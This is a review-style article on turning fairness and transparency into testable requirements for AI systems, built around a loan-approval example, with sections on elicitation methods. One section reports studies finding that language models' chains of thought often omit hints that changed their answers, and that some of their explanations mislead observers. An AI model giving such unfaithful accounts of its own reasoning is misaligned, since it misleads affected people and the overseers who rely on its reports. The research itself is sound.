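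These figures describe what people publish, which may differ from what they do. A company could use a precise threshold internally and still write a blog post about "equal treatment", and some of the 31 passages on monitoring and evaluation may describe tests without calling them tests. Search rankings also influenced which articles the researchers found, though an engineer looking for help online would probably have found mostly the same ones.

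The study misstates the impossibility theorem as requiring both a perfect algorithm and identical groups before fairness is possible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that either condition is enough. A reader who relies on the study's version might give up on combining fairness measures even when the groups' default rates are nearly equal.

### Do thresholds help or invite gaming?

The main argument for thresholds is that a requirement without one can never fail. If the limit is two points, a retrained model that widens the gap from one point to four fails the test.

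Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds gives lenders a financial reason to collect better data. When a model predicts poorly for one group, the burden usually falls on reliable people in that group, who are refused loans. Equalised odds shifts some of that burden to the lender, which can no longer use an accurate model for one group and a crude one for the other.

But a lender can also meet the same threshold in the wrong way. Refusing another 120 reliable borrowers in the second group would meet it immediately, while getting better data might take a year. A lender could also equalise approval rates and then offer women smaller loans or charge them higher interest. Or the gap could be small between women and men overall but large between women and men over 60, whom nobody compared. The previous section's warning against treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness applies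 here. The practitioners' confusion of fairness with accuracy is also relevant, because a team can optimise the wrong measure in good faith.

Several of these problems have partial remedies. The lender could cap wrongful refusals at 10% of reliable borrowers in each group, so that the software can't achieve equality by making everyone worse off. It could test loan size and interest as well as approval. It could also let an auditor choose some of the comparisons without telling the developers in advance. These remedies don't need a new definition of fairness, but they turn one requirement into five or six that someone has to maintain.

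A group measure also does not show what caused a gap. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics even though one seems fair and the other does not. A failed test gives the lender a reason to investigate, but passing does not prove that the software treated any particular woman properly.

### Fairness tests for language models

All the group measures above assume that a system gives one of two answers. A language model that explains a refusal can produce thousands of answers, and two applicants should not necessarily receive the same words.

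Testers have usually relied on metamorphic testing, in which they change a detail that should not matter, such as a name, and check whether the output changes. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a more structured method, CAFFE. Testers define each test case in a standard form that includes the intent of the prompt. The tool then generates the variants and compares the meaning of the responses instead of their wording. On three language models, CAFFE detected up to 60% more fairness violations than a leading metamorphic method.

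Comparing meanings, like individual fairness, requires a measure of similarity that is hard to define. Dwork and colleagues needed a measure of how similar two people are, and a tester of language models also needs one for how similar two answers are. A lenient measure might count "You may wish to check your credit file" as equivalent to "Your credit file contains an error, and here is how to correct it", even though only the second tells a refused applicant what to do. The lender can avoid some of this problem by asking yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it told the applicant how to correct an error. The ordinary group measures then apply to each question, but they don't detect differences that the questions leave out.

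A mortgage study shows how much a test of decisions alone can miss. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real applications from American neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each application, keeping the income, debts and loan the same but using the neighbourhood details of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. Four openly available language models then approved or denied each version and chose reasons for each denial from a list of nine.

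Three of the four models denied the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the others. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at almost the same rate, so it would have passed most tests of its decisions. But when it denied both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the original in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. An applicant given more reasons has more to fix before applying again.

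Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding instructions against bias, including an order to ignore the neighbourhood's population. The instructions did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes increased them. They also widened the gap in how often the models gave the reason "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest. Developers who write "Do not discriminate" in a system prompt therefore still need to test for bias.

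The study is a limited guide to current systems. The four models are small, and stronger ones may behave differently. The prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage outright, which a careful lender would leave out. The neighbourhoods' relative incomes could differ slightly, so race may not explain the whole gap. Every application came from someone a real lender had refused, so the results may not apply to stronger applicants.

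The findings still suggest a requirement the lender could adopt. When the software refuses both versions of an application, the average number of reasons should differ by no more than 0.1 between the two versions. Llama-3.1-8B would have failed this requirement for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, with averages of 2.46 and 2.27.

Even equal decisions and equal reasons would not rule out every risk. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that models with equal outputs can retain racial information internally that is capable of changing their decisions. The lender therefore needs to retest a requirement on behaviour whenever it changes the prompt or the model, even if the last test found no gap.

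### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could check whether a fairness requirement is testable by giving 20 independent testers the same requirement, software and data, and counting how many reach the same verdict. The testers would probably disagree about "shall treat applicants fairly" and almost all agree about the lender's version. For a language model, they would also need to agree on which answers count as equivalent, and a requirement that looks precise is most likely to fail at this step.

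It is harder to establish whether meeting the requirement makes lending fairer. Researchers could randomly assign lenders' teams a vague requirement, a single threshold, or a threshold with a ceiling on errors and a recorded reason for the choice. After two years, auditors would compare wrongful refusals, loan sizes, interest rates and explanations, including for groups the teams had not been told about. If the single threshold improved only the measure it named while other gaps grew, the critics would be right about gaming. If the other gaps also shrank, the threshold would have led teams to fix the underlying problem. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

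## Can transparency be written as a testable requirement?

A team can choose among competing formulas for fairness, but transparency has no standard formula. A tester given the requirement "The loan system shall be transparent" would not know whom to ask whether the system met it. A regulator might be satisfied because the lender records every decision, while an applicant who received a one-line refusal would not be.

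*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin et al., 2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines, more than any other principle. But the disclosures they recommended varied greatly, from source code to a system's limitations.

A team can make a transparency requirement testable by specifying who needs the information, what it should be about, why they need it and when. The purpose is easy to forget, but it affects what they need to know. For example, a loan applicant who wants to correct a mistake needs to know which entries counted against her. If she wants a loan next year, she needs to know how far her debts would have to fall.

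### Three requirements for the loan system

For a refused applicant, the lender's team might write:

> The refusal letter shall give the main reasons, at most four, so that the applicant can correct a wrong entry or decide whether to appeal. In a test before release, 100 people who have applied for loans shall each read a letter. At least 85 shall identify the entry that counted most and explain how to have it corrected.

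A loan officer needs different information, and needs it earlier:

> Before an officer confirms a refusal, the screen shall show the entries that raised the estimated risk most, and warn if the training data contained few similar applicants, so that the officer can decide whether to overrule the software. In a test with 200 refusals, 40 of them caused by a planted error, officers shall catch at least 32 of the errors and overrule at most eight of the 160 sound refusals.

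A planted error might be a relative's debts listed in the applicant's file. The test needs such cases because an explanation can also persuade officers to accept a wrong refusal. The team should give the same cases to officers who see no explanation, since experienced staff might catch 32 errors without one.

For an auditor, the team might write:

> For five years after each decision, the lender shall be able to show an auditor the data, model version and cut-off used, and any change a loan officer made, so that the auditor can check for unlawful discrimination. The auditor shall be able to reproduce the risk estimates for 50 randomly chosen decisions from the stored records within two working days.

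Even if all 50 succeed, up to about 6% of the lender's records could be faulty. The auditor could also reproduce an estimate exactly without learning why the model produced it.

Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (*From Quality Properties to Practice*, 2026) would add the explanation's form and level of detail to the requirement. They warn that too much precision can make a requirement infeasible or too restrictive. They also allow for changing the system so that fewer people need an explanation. For example, if applicants often ask why the form rejected their income figure, the lender could redesign the form.

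### Explainability as a quality

Most research on such requirements concerns explainability. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues used a hypothetical hiring system to examine how to elicit, specify and verify explainability requirements. They hoped their work would help make standardised certification possible. The paper introduced the fill-in-the-blanks template for explainability requirements.

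In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) developed this into a definition after reviewing 229 papers and holding a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. A system $S$ is explainable with respect to an aspect $X$, for an addressee $A$ in a context $C$, if and only if some explainer $E$ can give $A$ information $I$ that enables $A$ to understand $X$ in $C$. At the lender, $A$ might be a refused applicant, $X$ the refusal, $E$ the program that writes the letter and $I$ the reasons in it.

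Under this definition, the criterion is understanding, so a correct letter that no applicant could follow would fail. The definition does not separately require the information to be true, although one could argue that nobody understands a refusal if the reason given for it is false. Chazette and colleagues class loan officers as users and loan applicants as affected parties, and note that these groups' interests may conflict.

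### What organisations' own guidelines leave out

Engineers could copy requirements from companies' ethics guidelines if the guidelines filled in these blanks. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the published AI guidelines of 16 organisations, 13 Finnish and three global, including software companies, a banking group and two public bodies. Fourteen of the 16 covered transparency, and 13 of those treated explainability as part of it.

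The guidelines were most specific about the audience. Seven organisations wanted to explain their AI to customers and four to users. Five wanted to explain the data behind the AI, but only two wanted to explain the AI's limitations. One mentioned audits as an occasion for explanations, and two mentioned who or what should explain the AI. The researchers acknowledge that an organisation's guidelines may not reflect what it does.

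They turned their findings into a user-story template with blanks for the addressee, the aspect to be explained, the system, the explainer and the context. It leaves out the usual "so that" clause, which would give the purpose, and has no place for an acceptance criterion. In one of their examples, a user wants "understandable" explanations of the system's behaviour while using it, but two testers could easily disagree about whether a system provides them. In a longer version of the study, *Transparency and explainability of AI systems* (2023), they tried the template with practitioners and drew up a set of good practices.

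### A function or a quality

Lu and colleagues class transparency as functional and group it with human control and accountability as "meta-level governance issues". They propose one function that explains decisions and another that gives access to the system's artefacts, such as its data and documents. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) combine the perspectives of law, end users and machine learning engineers in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, and also class explainability as functional. *In Terms of Explainability* classes it as non-functional but adds that it depends on supporting requirements.

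Whether a team treats explainability as a function or a quality affects who does the work and when. If it is a function, the team puts "generate refusal letter" on its task list, gives it to a developer and checks that every refused applicant receives a letter with reasons. The task has a clear end, but the letters may be incomprehensible, and the team may have chosen a model long before anyone thought about explaining it. If explainability is a quality, the team considers it when choosing the model, sets a threshold and repeats the test after retraining. The danger then is that no one builds the letter because the whole team shares responsibility for explainability.

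The lender can avoid the choice by writing both. The applicant's requirement contains a function (a letter with up to four reasons) and a quality threshold (85 readers out of 100). If company rules force the team to file these in separate documents, the team should link them, because otherwise a developer could finish the letter without seeing the threshold.

### Conflicts with security, privacy and cost

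Chazette and colleagues also catalogued 57 qualities that explainability may affect. They collected the effects from the literature and compared them with the judgements of seven requirements engineers, only one of whom was a practitioner.

| Quality | Effect according to the literature | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Positive | Positive |
| Security | Both | Negative |
| Privacy | Both | Negative |
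| Trade secrets | Negative | Negative |
| Development cost | Negative | Negative |
| Accuracy | Both | Positive |

Explanations can expose sensitive data and help people game or attack a system. But they can also help users understand the system's security, and help developers find and remove inputs that reveal sensitive information. In the lender's softgoal graph, explanations gave reasons without the cut-off to deal with the security conflict.

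The costs continue after release. Chazette and colleagues note, for example, that when lending regulations change, developers may have to change the explanation module as well as the financial software. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes research in which overly complex explanations confused users, so a lender could spend more on a longer letter that is harder to understand.

### Does explaining a decision cost accuracy?

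The evidence that transparency conflicts with accuracy is weaker than the frequent repetition of the claim suggests. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for a possible trade-off but does not test it. Chazette and colleagues' catalogue records papers' claims that a model simple enough to explain may predict less well, but also that explanations can help developers find and fix errors. Vogelsang and Borg's data scientist reported that customers chose explainable models even though they were somewhat less accurate, but that is one person's account.

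The size of the conflict also depends on how the lender gets its explanations. Replacing a complex model with a simple one could lower accuracy. The lender could instead keep the complex model and add a program that explains its decisions. This leaves the decisions, and therefore their accuracy, unchanged, but the explanations may be wrong.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking language models to explain their answers made the answers less accurate. Rastogi's *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) found almost no difference in a small pilot with three models and 40 questions. Accuracy was 68.4% when the models gave reasons unprompted and 68.2% when they were asked for them.

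A lender can measure the conflict between explainability and accuracy by training a simple model and a complex one and testing both on the sample it collected for its fairness requirement. If the complex model wrongly refused 340 of the 3,400 reliable borrowers and the simple one refused 357, the simple model's rate of wrongful refusals would be half a percentage point higher. Without such a test, the claim that a model can't be explained without losing accuracy is a guess.

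### What a test can measure

According to *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a model is explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate to the model, uses language the audience can understand, and serves its purpose. Each condition needs its own test, but many teams may check only whether the information is there, which is easier.

A program can easily test whether information is present, for example by checking that every refusal letter contains between one and four reasons. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) supports measuring the information itself, since it defines explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". A presence test can also check for a chatbot's legally required disclosure. It doesn't check whether the information is true, so a letter with four false reasons would pass.

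Testing **understanding** requires people, and Chazette and colleagues point out that researchers already have ways to measure it, such as questionnaires and usability tests. The applicant's requirement relies on such a test, and the officer's also tests whether the explanation serves its purpose. However, a clear and convincing letter can pass a test of understanding even if the model refused the loan for a reason it doesn't mention.

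**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Researchers distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites an argument that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. A common method is to change an input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

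Suppose a letter gives high existing debts as the main reason for a refusal. A tester lowers the debts to a typical level for approved applicants and runs the model again. The estimated risk should fall. If it falls further when the tester changes the applicant's years in her current job, which the letter never mentions, the letter has left out the main reason. The lender could therefore add a sentence to the applicant's requirement:

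> In 95% of letters, changing the main entry the letter mentions to its typical value among approved applicants shall lower the estimated risk more than doing the same to any entry the letter does not mention.

Testing an explanation by changing one entry at a time works reasonably well for a model that calculates a risk from a fixed set of entries, although it can create unrealistic applicants and miss combinations of causes. Tests of faithfulness also rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions about the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. A requirement for "faithful reasons" should therefore specify the test.

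### Whether language models' stated reasons are faithful

Language models can write a fluent explanation for any decision, and many produce a chain of thought, text in which they reason towards an answer. To check whether that text reveals what drove the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a note that a user favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

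*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 openly available models, six kinds of hint and 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Some of that gap may exist because final answers are much shorter. But a refused applicant would receive the final answer, so a lender that tested only the reasoning text could overestimate how much applicants learn.

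Young's percentages also depend on who or what classifies the cases. In related work, he applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A lender with an 80% threshold could pass or fail depending on which method it chose.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, cases from seven datasets, such as whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Other language models then predicted the answer to a slightly different real case, with and without the explanation. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without it and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

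$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

For example, if explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, they eliminate 30% of the predictors' mistakes (0.09/0.30), so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information unavailable to other models.

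But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. In the income cases, by contrast, explanations misled predictors more often when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did.

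Young's and Mayne's results are compatible, because an explanation can omit a hint and still help an observer predict most other decisions. The omission may matter more to a refused applicant, because she wants to know what happened in her own case.

Rastogi tested explanations based on something missing, which lenders often give. He had language models choose between candidates and explain what a rejected one lacked, then added the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, adding the fact changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group of models showed no significant effect. In the pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was already in the text. The lender would make the same mistake if it refused an applicant for lack of proof of income when the payslips were in the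 file.

### Consequences for an explanation requirement

These results give the lender good reason not to let a language model invent explanations for the loan model's decisions. A separate program can compute which entries affected a decision, and the language model can put them into plain words. The dementia study did this and checked the text by splitting it into single claims and comparing each with a source. The lender could require that at least 495 of 500 letters contain no claim that contradicts the computed reasons or the applicant's file. The lender would still need the test with changed entries, because the computed reasons could be wrong.

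If a language model makes the decision itself, the lender can only test its explanations statistically. It could adapt Mayne and colleagues' method and allow at most 5% of explanations to be highly misleading. All ten models for which they list this share would have failed, and the best had 5.8%. The lender would have to accept a looser limit, have people check the reasons, or use a simpler model for the decision.

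The test would also have to repeat each case several times, because both answers and explanations can vary between runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations partly for this reason. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models reported their own state differently when a situation was framed differently, even though the state had not changed.

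Auditors may eventually have a better option than reading explanations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect its use of a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifiers did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and afterwards they did better. A lender that uses another company's model over the internet usually cannot inspect that activity, so its contract would have to give auditors access.

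### A trial with known reasons

Faithfulness tests are hard to judge, mainly because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained model's decision. Researchers could get around this by using the version of the loan software that has hand-written rules, where the reason for every refusal is on record. They could also train models with a planted influence, such as a heavy penalty for applicants from one district, and write some letters that mention the influence and some that do not. Several teams would then apply different faithfulness tests without knowing which letters were honest. If the tests agreed and caught nearly all the dishonest letters, a lender could write "faithful reasons" into a requirement with some confidence. If the tests disagreed, the lender could promise only to pass a particular test.

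A randomised trial could show whether the requirement helps applicants. The lender would randomly send each refused applicant one of three letters: its usual letter, one that had passed only the test of understanding, or one that had also passed a test of faithfulness. It would then compare how many people in each group corrected a real error or won an appeal. If the last two groups did equally well, the faithfulness test would have added little for applicants, although an auditor might still want it. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reviewed 43 studies and named explainability among the areas that needed more research, and this trial would be a useful start.

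## Do elicitation methods change what teams write down?

A team that knows how to write a testable fairness requirement will not write one if nobody raises the subject. Elicitation methods are meant to prompt teams to raise it. A method could lead a team to write more requirements, write better ones, or build a system that treats people better. Most studies have measured the first two effects, and there is little evidence on the third.

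### ECCOLA cards and ethical user stories

ECCOLA is a deck of 21 cards on AI ethics that Ville Vakkuri and colleagues developed in Finland. The cards cover eight themes, including transparency, data and accountability. Each card explains why its topic matters, recommends actions and gives a practical example. A team chooses the cards relevant to its next task, keeps them at hand while working, and then checks whether it did what it planned.

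The team can record the results as ethical user stories, which are ordinary user stories about an ethical concern. Halme, Agbese and colleagues describe a two-phase procedure in *Ethical User stories*. In a workshop, people who know the project discuss each card for about ten minutes and write notes. Developers then turn each usable note into a story with an acceptance criterion.

At the lender, a loan officer discussing a fairness card might note that people who work 20 hours a week seem to be refused more often. A developer could turn this into a story:

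> As a part-time worker, I want the software to judge my income and debts without counting my hours against me, so that I have the same chance of a loan as a full-time worker with the same finances.
>
> **Acceptance criterion:** Given 500 test applications, when the team changes only the weekly hours and runs the software again, then no decision changes.

The test would still miss proxies, such as occupations in which many people work part time.

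### Tests of the cards

Some of ECCOLA's developers tested the cards in a master's course at the University of Jyväskylä. Fifteen student teams spent six weeks on a software project for a real company. Nine teams used four ECCOLA cards, and the other six used placebo cards that explained how to write user stories but did not discuss ethics.

Among teams that used the ECCOLA cards, 61% of user stories were mainly about people rather than technology, compared with 31% in the other group. The cards did not lead teams to write more, as both groups averaged about 20 stories per team, 298 in total. The ECCOLA stories also met 61% of the INVEST criteria on average, compared with 53% for the other group. INVEST is a checklist of six qualities that a good user story should have, such as being testable and independent of other stories.

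It is less clear that the stories were more ethical. A story about making a screen easier to use can count as about people, and usability came up in 29% of the ECCOLA stories but only 9% of the others. Security, the subject of one of the four cards, came up in 15% of stories in both groups. The other cards covered stakeholders, reliability, and privacy and data, so the experiment did not test whether a card on fairness leads to fairness requirements. The ECCOLA teams also had more agile development experience, and with only 15 teams the differences could be due to chance.

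Halme and colleagues describe a port-terminal project that applied the method in industry. Finnish companies and research institutes were planning "smart" terminals, and over six months in 2021 the researchers collected ethical requirements for the movement of passengers through them. The project partner responsible for passenger flow chose five cards, on traceability, privacy, security, safety and auditability. None was about fairness, which shows a weakness of letting teams choose their own cards, since a team that has never thought about fairness may not choose the cards that cover it.

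The workshops led to 125 ethical user stories about passenger flow. Seven doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher wrote them, and four of the eight had no software development experience. In one story, a passenger wants to know what data the terminal collects and why. Its acceptance criterion requires a detailed document that customers can have on request. A terminal could meet this criterion even if no passenger ever requested the document.

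The project received the stories as recommendations, which the partner responsible for passenger flow still had to validate. The researchers do not report that anyone built software from them. *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) later drew on 689 user stories from student and industry settings to define the concept and give practical advice. This collection is much larger, but it still only shows what people wrote.

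### Value-based engineering

Value-based engineering starts from what stakeholders care about rather than from a deck of topics. IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard from 2021, sets out the process. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) summarises it in three steps: identify the stakeholders and their concerns about values, translate those values into technical requirements, and repeatedly check that the system behaves accordingly.

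The second step relies on the view, explained in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), that systems bear values, and that their characteristics can uphold or undermine what people care about. Engineers therefore look for the characteristic responsible for each problem. Suppose a refused applicant tells the lender that she felt humiliated because she had to explain her divorce to three employees. The value at stake is dignity, and the characteristic is that the software doesn't store explanations. The team could require it to show each loan officer what the applicant has already explained. A fairness checklist would probably have missed this problem, since the software may treat all applicants the same way.

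Researchers have applied the method to smart toys, food-delivery apps and telemedicine platforms, among other products. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* uses it to identify which values a career-counselling chatbot undermined. These applications show that the method can be used on real products, but showing that it finds more than ordinary interviews would require comparing the two.

Values can also conflict, and it helps to find the conflicts before anyone writes code. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) models values as goals and turns them into rules that software can check for conflicts. At the lender, one rule might require the system to give reasons whenever an applicant asks, while another forbids it to reveal anything during a fraud investigation. A tool could flag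 the conflict, but the lender would have to decide which rule takes priority. The researchers demonstrated their approach in one case, a network of medical body sensors, which shows that it is feasible.

### Checklists and question banks

A checklist takes less effort than either method. An analyst goes through a list of topics or questions with each stakeholder and records the needs they raise. The best evidence on when to use one is *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025), a study of personnel management software at a large German IT consulting company. Employees described what they wanted the software to explain. The checklist was a taxonomy of explanation needs, with categories such as "system behaviour" and "privacy and security".

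Nine employees saw the checklist from the start of their interviews. Another nine first answered without it, then saw it and could add more.

| | Without the checklist | Checklist from the start | Checklist added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees | 9 | 9 others | The first 9 again |
| Different needs per person | 10.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 |
| Different needs per hour of everyone's time | 12.7 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
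| Needs about security or privacy | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Klünder recommends asking openly first and introducing the checklist afterwards, because showing it too early may narrow people's thinking. However, the rise from 10.7 to 14.8 is weak evidence for the checklist itself. The second figure includes the first, so it could not have been lower, and simply asking "Anything else?" might also have produced more answers. The comparison between the two groups of nine is fairer, and in it the checklist added only one need per person.

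The last row is more relevant to neglected qualities, because nobody in the interviews raised security or privacy until they saw it on the list. The numbers are tiny, but people may also have views on fairness that they do not mention unless asked.

The method of asking also mattered. An online survey of 188 people found 364 different needs, far more than the interviews, but only about two per person. With the checklist added later, just 25 needs came up in both the survey and the interviews. A lender that relied on one method would therefore miss much of what the other could find. But a longer list may include needs nobody would miss. Klünder cites research on a "why-not mentality", in which users say yes to every explanation they are offered because they see no disadvantage.

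Other lists address ethics directly. *AI for All* (Bano, Zowghi and colleagues, 2023) condenses academic papers and published guidelines into 23 themes on diversity and inclusion, grouped under humans, data, process, system and governance. It also provides a user-story template that focuses on people with diverse attributes. Four experts used the themes and template to write requirements for two example systems. No comparable group did the task without these aids, so it is hard to tell how much the experts would have written anyway.

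Many evaluations of elicitation tools measure what users think of them. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) summarises two. In one, 40 computing students found a deck of 26 interactive ethics cards practical and good for raising awareness. In the other, 14 practitioners found a set of 22 guidelines from Nokia Bell Labs usable. These results have some value because teams are unlikely to keep using a tool they dislike, but a team can like a tool and still write the same requirements it would have written without it.

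### Goal models for data

Loan officers and applicants may have little to say about training data, although unfair treatment often starts there. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) offers non-experts a ready-made goal model, related to the softgoal graph the lender drew for transparency. Its four main goals are data quantity, quality, management and ethics. Ethics covers legality, privacy, safety and freedom from discrimination.

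The lender would use it as follows:

1. **Keep the fixed goals.** Some goals, such as having enough complete data, matter for every project.
2. **Adjust for the type of prediction.** Repayment or default is a choice between two classes. With 30 attributes per applicant, the model sets a threshold of 300 past loans and a target of 3,000.
3. **Adjust for the context.** Loan decisions seriously affect people's lives, so freedom from discrimination becomes a goal of high importance. The team must also check that the records represent the groups who will apply.
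4. **Score each dataset.** The team rates how well the data meets each goal, and the model combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. A dataset needs at least 70, and otherwise the team has to improve or replace it.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, partly from practitioners' blogs. A set of 300 loans would be far too small for the lender's fairness test, which needs about 1,700 reliable borrowers of each sex. The model measures the balance between repaid and defaulted loans, so a perfectly balanced dataset could contain hardly any women. The combined score could also hide a poor rating on discrimination, so the lender should set a separate minimum for that goal.

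The researchers applied the goal model to two past projects. One aimed to detect anaemia from videos of fingertips. It had planned to recruit 100 participants but recruited 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with more severe anaemia. The project stopped after the system proved inaccurate for people with fair skin. When evaluated with the goal model, the planned data looked promising, but the data actually collected had serious problems. However, the researchers already knew how the project had ended, and no newcomer to machine learning tested the model.

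### Who does the prioritising

Writing down a requirement achieves little if the team then gives it low priority. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* reports an experiment on whether a team's make-up affects how it prioritises requirements. Fifty-four software students worked in 27 random pairs on a fictional AI system for approving loans. Each pair had about an hour to give 24 user stories a priority from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high). Eight stories promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One story proposed extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods.

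The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both identified as heterosexual.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fair story top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair story (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total decisions in favour of fairness (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Decisions against fairness (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

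The paper's title overstates these results. The overall advantage is 0.42 of a decision out of 16, and it combines opposite differences, since the LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more unfair stories but gave top priority to fewer fair ones. The researchers did not run significance tests because the sample was too small. They classified the pairs after the task, partly to protect students' privacy, so the two groups may also have differed in gender, race or experience. A pair of two gay students would have counted as diverse, so the study cannot separate the effect of mixing perspectives from the views of individual students.

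The instructions also told students to lower the priority of any story they considered potentially unfair. Most teams get no such instruction, so in that respect the experiment tested how well students recognise unfairness when told to look for it. The written comments are still suggestive, because the LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion, while the other pairs emphasised profit and technical needs more.

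Describing the people affected may also help. The experiment builds on work by Ayoola and colleagues, who found that user personas (short profiles of imaginary users) encouraged developers to give antisocial features lower priority. A lender could try personas much sooner than it could change its staff.

### Language models as requirements writers

Language models can produce requirements in minutes. In *Automated Non-Functional Requirements Generation in Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Almonte, Boominathan and Nascimento (2025) gave eight models 34 functional requirements from older software projects and got 1,593 non-functional ones. Ten experienced professionals rated a sample of 174 for validity, with an average score of 4.63 out of 5.

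The models therefore wrote plausible requirements, but Almonte and colleagues had prompted them to use the nine qualities in the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which still do not include fairness or transparency. A model that follows an incomplete list can reproduce its gaps. Almonte and colleagues left fairness and transparency to future work, and the professionals did not score whether the models had missed anything important.

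Language models sometimes raise ethics even when the prompt does not mention it. In *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), three models read summaries of research on AI systems and wrote ten user stories for each summary. Among the 1,260 stories the researchers examined, 33% of those by Gemini 1.5 Flash, 20% of those by o1-mini and 15% of those by Llama 3.1 70B mentioned or implied an ethical principle. Fairness and transparency were among the most common principles. However, more than a third of all the stories were ambiguous, and no set of ten covered everything its system needed.

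The same three researchers tested ethical requirements directly in their study of "ethics advocates". They interviewed one researcher about each of two systems, an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and a detector of fake reviews, using ECCOLA cards on transparency, data and fairness. The interviews took about half an hour each and produced 21 requirements. The team then gave descriptions of the systems to Gemini 1.5 Flash, both in a single prompt and in a conversation between four agents. One agent wrote requirements, a second checked their quality, a third criticised them as an ethics advocate and a fourth recorded the result.

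| | Single prompt | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements generated | 45 | 53 |
| Interview requirements covered (of 21) | 14 | 14 |
| Relevant requirements that only this approach found | 5 | 16 |

The agents and the single prompt each covered two-thirds of the requirements identified in the interviews. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures, 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt, but these count several generated versions of the same requirement as separate successes. The agents' advantage was in the additional requirements they produced, such as a plan for responding to incidents.

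Neither approach included the basic requirement that people who contribute data to the sign-language app sign a consent form. The single prompt produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but not consistently when the researchers repeated it. For the main comparison, they ran each approach once per system, so another run could give different totals.

The agents also filled in numbers, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals. This makes a requirement testable, but nobody had decided that 72 hours was acceptable. Elsewhere they left blanks, for example for the largest gap allowed between groups. For a lender, a blank is safer than an invented tolerance because someone has to notice it. Yamani and colleagues want people to fill in such blanks, and they warn that organisations could use automatic drafts for "ethics-washing", looking responsible without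 consulting anyone.

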